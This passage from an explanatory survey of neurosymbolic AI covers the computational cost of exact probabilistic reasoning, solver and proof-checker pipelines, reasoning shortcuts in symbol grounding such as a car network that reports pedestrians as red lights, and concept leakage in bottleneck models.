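The two arrangements also support different explanations. We can truthfully say that CASPER's layer replaced "square" because of the rule about yellow shapes. A network trained with a penalty may have learned to apply the rule, or its outputs may merely fit the rule most of the time. Researchers would have to intervene on its internal states to find out which, as they would with any other network.

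### The cost of exact reasoning

To find the probability of an answer, DeepProbLog has to account for every reading of the images that gives that answer. When the task is to add two single digits, at most ten readings give the same sum. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible readings, and 10,000 of them add up to 9,999. Semantic loss requires the same kind of calculation, called weighted model counting.

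*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) shows that calculating the training signal exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Even approximating it with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. Some problems have shortcuts, such as adding long numbers column by column and carrying, instead of comparing whole numbers. Konathala and colleagues point out that one system uses a hand-coded version of this shortcut to add 100-digit numbers exactly. The shortcut doesn't directly apply to adding up a long list of single digits, and the same system ran out of time on lists of more than 16 digits.

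Researchers have therefore developed approximations. The question whether the two images add up to 1 shows how some of them work:

| Method | Probability that the sum is 1 |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.50 |
| Keep only the most probable pair | 0.48 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.49 |
| Search with bounds, stopped early | between 0.48 and 0.58 |

A system called Scallop keeps a fixed number of the most probable combinations (in this example, one). Fuzzy logic replaces "and" and "or" with simple arithmetic. One common version treats the two pairs as independent events and calculates 1 − 0.52 × 0.98, although the images cannot show both pairs at once. The system A-NeSI trains a second neural network to estimate the answer.

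*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) introduces the search with bounds, which considers whole groups of readings. It can reject every reading in which the first digit is 2 or more, because none of them can add up to 1. Suppose it then examines the readings that start with 0 and confirms a probability of 0.48. Only the readings that start with 1 remain, and their total probability is 0.1. If the search stops there, the answer must lie between 0.48 and 0.58. The user can therefore see how large the error could be, which the other approximations do not guarantee.

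Valentin and colleagues compared these systems on sums of two numbers, again training them without digit labels:

| Method | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit | Four-digit | Eight-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0% | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | out of time |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| Scallop, most probable combinations | 82.6% | 75.2% | out of time | out of time |
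| A-NeSI | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

For four-digit numbers, stopping early cut the reasoning time per example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27. For eight-digit numbers, its accuracy varied widely between runs. The comparison also understates A-NeSI's accuracy, since its developers reached 92.6 per cent on four-digit numbers with much longer training.

The exact method's accuracy can fall on longer numbers without its reasoning getting worse, because longer numbers contain more digits to misread. If a sum is right only when the network reads every digit correctly, accuracies of 91.0 per cent on two-digit numbers and 83.2 per cent on four-digit numbers both imply that it read about 97.7 per cent of digits correctly.

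Approximations can do more harm on less orderly problems. Maene and colleagues used formulas from a competition for programs that count a formula's solutions to check whether each approximation would push a network's outputs in the same direction as the exact calculation. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, fuzzy logic averaged between 0.54 and 0.64, and simple random sampling averaged at most 0.04. Their own method, which samples only combinations that satisfy the formula, averaged between 0.72 and 0.82, but it needs a logic solver to find those combinations. None of the fast methods they tried reliably raised the probability of satisfying the formulas, even on problems that exact solvers handled easily.

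Random sampling works better as the network improves. If an untrained network guesses the eight digits in 1720 + 2196, only about one guess in 25,500 gives the right total, so the samples contain almost no information. In Maene and colleagues' experiment with four-digit numbers, the samples provided good guidance after about 700 training steps.

*EM-NeSy* (2026) reduces the computing resources needed in another way. It calculates labels such as "96 per cent a 0, 4 per cent a 1" and trains the network on them directly, so training doesn't pass through the calculations of the symbolic part. For 100-digit addition, this cut peak memory use from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes. The labels can come from an approximate method, but training may fail if they are too noisy.

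Marra and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation needed remains a major challenge, but they reject the general claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale. What is feasible depends on the problem's structure and the accuracy required. CASPER, for example, handled sums of 1,024 digits and guaranteed that its total was the correct sum of the digits it had read. But Konathala and colleagues trained it with full supervision, so it did not have to infer the digits from their sums.

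### Solvers and proof checkers

In the third arrangement, the model and the symbolic program are separate. A language model can translate a problem into a formula or code, send it to a solver and use the result. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, note that the reliability of such a system depends on the tool itself, which tool the model chooses and how it combines the results.

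Suppose a language model extracts the three facts from a loan applicant's letter and sends them to a solver that applies the lender's rule. If the applicant wrote "I hope to find a guarantor" and the model records that there is one, the solver will approve the loan by valid deduction from a false premise.

Konathala and colleagues combined a language model with a solver to solve Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits. One network reads the handwritten clues, and the language model Qwen2.5-14B, which the researchers had trained further on such puzzles, fills in the board. CASPER's layer then corrects violations of the rules, another network erases doubtful cells, and a solver completes the board again. After CASPER's layer, 65.3 per cent of the boards were fully correct, and at the end 81.8 per cent were. The solver can explain why a digit must go in a certain cell, given the digits already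 on the board, but not why the other network erased one doubtful digit and kept another.

Outside checks can also control a process with many steps. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose a system for drug manufacturers, which must follow a fixed procedure when something goes wrong in production. The procedure determines the next step, and a language model carries it out. When the model has to classify the severity of a fault, for example, a checking layer confirms that the answer is "minor", "major" or "critical" and that a critical fault triggers a report to the regulator. If the check fails, the layer sends the model the requirement it broke, and the model tries again. The layer can prevent a missing approval or a skipped step, but it can't check whether the classification is right, so it would accept "minor" for a dangerous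 contamination.

Mathematics allows much stronger checks. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a program writes out a proof in full, and a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network to guide its search for such proofs. Chiatti and colleagues note that Lean guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result that helps prove the main one.

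Checking a proof doesn't provide that explanation, because a proof doesn't show how its author found it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. This fully justifies the result, and Lean would accept it whether its author remembered it from school, worked it out from examples or tried a thousand other approaches first. A log of AlphaProof's search could show which steps it tried, but not why the network rated one step above another.

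For a theorem, people usually need the justification, since the theorem is true however somebody found the proof. The same can hold for a decision if the rules completely determine the result. For example, if a lender's rule requires a clean record or a guarantor, an applicant with neither can see from the rule that the lender had to refuse, provided the facts are right.

Often, however, the rules allow more than one answer. Suppose they allow a loan of any amount up to €10,000, and a model proposes €3,000. A checker can prove that €3,000 is allowed, but the same proof would work for €8,000. An applicant who asks why the loan is so small needs to know how the model chose the amount.

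### Explanations that stop at the symbols

When rules make the decision, an explanation can follow every step from the network's predictions to the result. Marra and colleagues consider this an advantage over penalties, because the rules remain when the system decides and users can inspect them. But they add that such explanations are faithful only to the symbolic part and do not show how the network produced its symbols.

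In the addition example, the rule fully explains how 0.8 and 0.6 contribute 0.48 to the answer, but not why the network gave the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 0. The network might have responded to the shape of the digit or to a mark in the corner of the image. Marra and colleagues suggest using the rules to explain the symbolic part and circuit tracing to explain the network.

The guarantees have the same limit. A checker can prove that a decision follows from "this applicant has a guarantor", but the lender can rely on that proof only if the network's "guarantor" means a person who has agreed to repay the loan.

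## Symbols that do not mean what their names say

Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol, such as "guarantor", and the things it names. Programmers who write a rule know what its names mean, but the network in a neurosymbolic model has to learn what each name stands for. Labelling every concept in every input is expensive, so the training examples usually show only the final decisions. The network may then learn wrong meanings that still lead to correct decisions under the rules, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

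### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem. A network reports whether each picture from the car's camera contains a pedestrian or a red light, and a rule makes the car stop if the network reports either. The training pictures are labelled with the right action, "stop" or "go", but not with the reason for it. The network can therefore report a red light whenever a picture contains a pedestrian, and training will never correct it, because the car should stop in both cases. More pictures would not help, because a network with this fault gets the action right for every combination of pedestrians and lights.

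When this car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light. The explanation is faithful to the rule's part of the decision, since the symbol "red light" did trigger the rule. But a passenger would naturally take it as a statement about the road, and that statement is false.

Suppose engineers now install the same network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may drive through a red light, but not if there is a pedestrian. If the network reports pedestrians and red lights alike as "red light", the result is:

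| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | Ambulance should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | goes | goes | go |
| Red light | red light | stops | goes | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops | goes | stop |
| Both | red light | stops | goes | stop |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians, even though its rule forbids this and it applies the rule correctly.

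### Counting the assignments that fit

To find out how many such mistakes a task allows, we can list what the network might report in each situation. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into a decision. An assignment α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the data. The intended assignment always reports the truth, so α(g) = g. Every other assignment that fits is a shortcut.

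The car has four possible combinations. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must identify it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can output any of the three for each of them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that fit the training data, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that lead to the same decision multiply the number of fitting assignments by M to the power of M. Only the intended assignment would fit if each decision came from a single combination, for example if the labels distinguished stopping for a light, for a pedestrian and for both.

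This count assumes that the network can learn any assignment. A more restricted network has fewer shortcuts. Adding two handwritten digits, for example, has no shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately and the training data include every pair. Two 4s add up to 8, and no other pair of equal digits does, so the network must read each 4 as a 4 to get the sum right. This helps explain why DeepProbLog's networks could learn to read digits when trained only on sums.

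With fewer pairs, the shortcuts return. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data show only that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, as do the 1 and the 2. If the network must give each kind of image a different digit, eight assignments fit the data. Under one of them, the network reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

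We can work out how much different kinds of extra information would help:

| The network learns from | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 8 |
| The sums and the products of the same pairs | 4 |
| The sums and which digit in each pair is larger | 2 |
| The sums, the products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The sums and a label for the 1 | 2 |
| The sums and labels for the 1 and the 0 | 1 |

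Products identify the digits in each pair but not their order, and comparisons give only the order. Takemura and colleagues say that four assignments of digits to symbols remain possible after labelling the 1. But that label also fixes the 2, so only the 0 and the 3 can still be swapped, which leaves two assignments.

Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping any two digits must break the rules. But a task can pass this check and still have shortcuts. Suppose we arrange the digits 0, 1 and 2 in a circle, and the data show only that image B comes one step after A, and C one step after B. Then A, B and C could be 0, 1, 2, or 1, 2, 0, or 2, 0, 1. All three fit the data, but the check misses them because no swap of two digits turns one into another.

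Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is even harder. Programs can still check smaller tasks before anyone trains a model, and other programs can estimate the number of shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that guarantees a model has learned the intended concepts if no shortcuts remain and certain other conditions hold. The input must determine which concepts are present, the concepts must determine the decision, and the model must combine probabilities in a suitable way, as DeepProbLog does. The guarantee applies only to models that fit the training decisions perfectly.

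### Right sums from misread digits

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how far apart the accuracy of decisions and concepts can be. They trained models to add handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones, which left 49 possible shortcuts. They then compared several remedies:

| Training | Semantic loss: sums | Semantic loss: digits | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits |
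|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 99% | 8% | 87% | 8% |
| Also redraw the images | 99% | 1% | 75% | 17% |
| Also use all digits evenly | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Also labels for every 4 and 9 | 99% | 30% | 75% | 1% |
| All three of these additions | 99% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| First train on one labelled image per digit, with altered copies | 98% | 52% | 95% | 64% |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

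When trained with the semantic loss, which penalises breaking a rule, the model got 99 per cent of the sums right but classified only 8 per cent of the digits correctly. Guessing would get about 10 per cent right, but a network can score lower if it consistently mistakes one digit for another.

Training the network to redraw each image from the digit it outputs discourages it from merging two digits, because the same output could not reproduce both. But it can still swap them and draw a 3 whenever it outputs a 4. Encouraging it to use all ten digits also leaves such swaps possible. Labels address the problem directly, but a flexible network can learn the labelled cases and misclassify the rest. In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, people would have to label every combination of concepts.

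The most successful remedy used prototypes. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the prototype for a digit is the average of the lists for its labelled images. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the more probable that digit becomes. When training adjusts the network to get a sum right, the adjustment also depends on which labelled digits the images resemble. Training an ordinary network on the extra labels first helped much less, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement. When the training on labels was repeated before every pass through the sums, the semantic-loss model classified 95 per cent of the digits correctly, but DeepProbLog only 84 per cent.

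Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every example. The proof assumes that the lists of numbers the network produces for examples of the same concept form a separate cluster. Handwritten digits fit this assumption well, but it is harder to meet with street scenes.

The method was also tested on real driving pictures with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 0.08 for its concepts, where 1 is perfect, although it got 77 per cent of the actions right. Prototypes based on 126 labelled pictures doubled the concept score to 0.16, which is still very low.

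Part of the difficulty comes from the data. Some concepts are rare, and the labels record what made the car stop rather than everything in view. Two of the pictures show pedestrians crossing the road, but only one has the label "person", because in the other the car had stopped for a red light. A network that correctly spotted the pedestrians in both would be marked wrong on the picture without that label. The people who label the data also need to agree on what a concept's name means.

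### When one assignment is left and training still fails

Adding rules can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested how well this works in practice. They began with images of the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine the 0 and the 1. But the network could read the 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The results, as the share of digits read correctly, were:

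| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, valid pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

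About 41 per cent of the test images are 0s and 1s, so we would expect a score of 41 per cent from a network that reads those correctly and has taken a shortcut on the rest. A shortcut of this kind can't explain the much lower scores, because every reading that fits the sums gets the 0s and 1s right. A network that scores 0.2 per cent has not learned the sums at all.

Takemura and Inoue attribute the failures to how the systems connect rules to networks. In their own method and in NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training, each network output corresponds to one definite logical statement. The fuzzy methods can partly satisfy a rule without selecting any one digit. This explanation may be right, but DeepProbLog learns digits well from a full range of sums, so its near-zero score may come more from the unusual training set than from its design. NeurASP's two rows also show that the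 wording of a rule can matter. With 0 + 2 included, NeurASP read 97.4 per cent of the digits correctly when the program listed the valid pairs, but only 41.1 per cent when the program stated addition as a general rule.

A network can also satisfy a rule by never meeting the rule's condition. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The semantic-loss model never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it never broke the rule, but it recognised no 6s. NeurASP also recognised none, despite its success with the sums. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3 per cent of them.

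### Finding the doubtful concepts

If some shortcuts remain, users can try to find out which concepts they affect, for example by training several networks on the same task and comparing their outputs. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, but all of them will agree on green lights if the rules and data determine that concept. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that trains five to ten networks to disagree wherever the rules and data allow, and averages their answers. People can then label only the concepts on which the networks disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

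A single network is usually too confident to give this warning, partly because many systems treat concepts as independent to save computation. Suppose the car's network has enough information to determine that the car should stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. It should give each reason a probability of 0.5 and rule out "neither". But if it treats the two as independent, "neither" gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so does "go". Training penalises this, and the network can avoid the penalty by becoming certain of one reason, even if it is the wrong one.

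### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models usually avoid the problem of unlabelled concepts, because their designers train them on labels for each concept. But a predicted concept can match its label and still contain information beyond what the concept means, which is called leakage.

Suppose a lender's bottleneck model predicts whether an applicant has a steady income and a clean record, but has no concept for a guarantor. Among applicants with a steady income but no clean record, the lender approves only those with a guarantor. For this group, the network can give the income concept a value of 0.95 with a guarantor and 0.75 without one. Both values count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. The second part of the model can then approve applicants in this group whose value is above 0.85. Its decisions are correct, but the explanation "steady income"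 hides that approval depended on having a guarantor.

Suppose an employee checks the payslips of an applicant without a guarantor and sets the income value to 1 to confirm it. The model switches from refusal to approval, although the employee only confirmed the model's own income prediction. This happens because correcting a leaky concept also overwrites the information hidden in it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode clues about the spread in the value for grade. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

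They measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In one of their artificial tasks, the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts holds. If all four combinations are equally common, the true value of one concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. A predicted value that fully revealed the answer would provide 0.81 bits. Any information above 0.31 bits that a predicted value provides about the answer is leakage from the task. Information can also leak between concepts. The true concepts are independent here, so any information their predicted values share has leaked.

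Parisini and colleagues compared three models on this task. One passed on only "yes" or "no" and learned its concepts separately from the answer, which rules out leakage. Another passed on probabilities and learned both together, and its values for the first concept varied with the answer and the other concept. When the researchers reduced the weight of the concept labels in training to a hundredth, those values resembled the answer more than the concept. Across a range of models, their leakage scores predicted differences in performance after users corrected concepts better than earlier measures did.

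Leakage can be useful in practice because a list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model restricted to it will make avoidable mistakes. Concept embedding models deliberately let more information through by passing on several numbers for each concept, as Dominici and colleagues' causal models do. Concept embedding models were presented in 2022 as a way to keep a model interpretable without losing accuracy, and they often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks.

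Parisini and colleagues reply that these models still trade one for the other and favour accuracy. In their tests, the models performed well mainly because of the extra information about the answer, so the named concepts explain only part of each decision. This reply is convincing wherever people rely on the explanations or correct the concepts. Leakage may do no harm to someone who needs only accurate answers. But if the hidden information matters as much as the spread of a cancer, designers can often make it a separate concept that a clinician can check.

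### Evidence for the concepts

An explicit rule, a causal graph or a sufficient reason stated in terms of concepts establishes how a decision follows from those concepts, provided that no other information reaches the decision through them. The step from the input to the concepts needs separate evidence.

Accurate decisions are poor evidence that a model's concepts mean what their names say, since the semantic-loss model got nearly every sum right while misreading most of the digits. Engineers need to compare the reported concepts with reliable labels, and to include cases that separate concepts which usually lead to the same decision, such as pictures in the car example that show a pedestrian and a green light, or a red light and an empty road. They must check what the network reports for these pictures as well as whether the car stops. If a model passes on probabilities or lists of numbers,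 they also need to replace each concept with a "yes" or "no" and see whether the decisions change.
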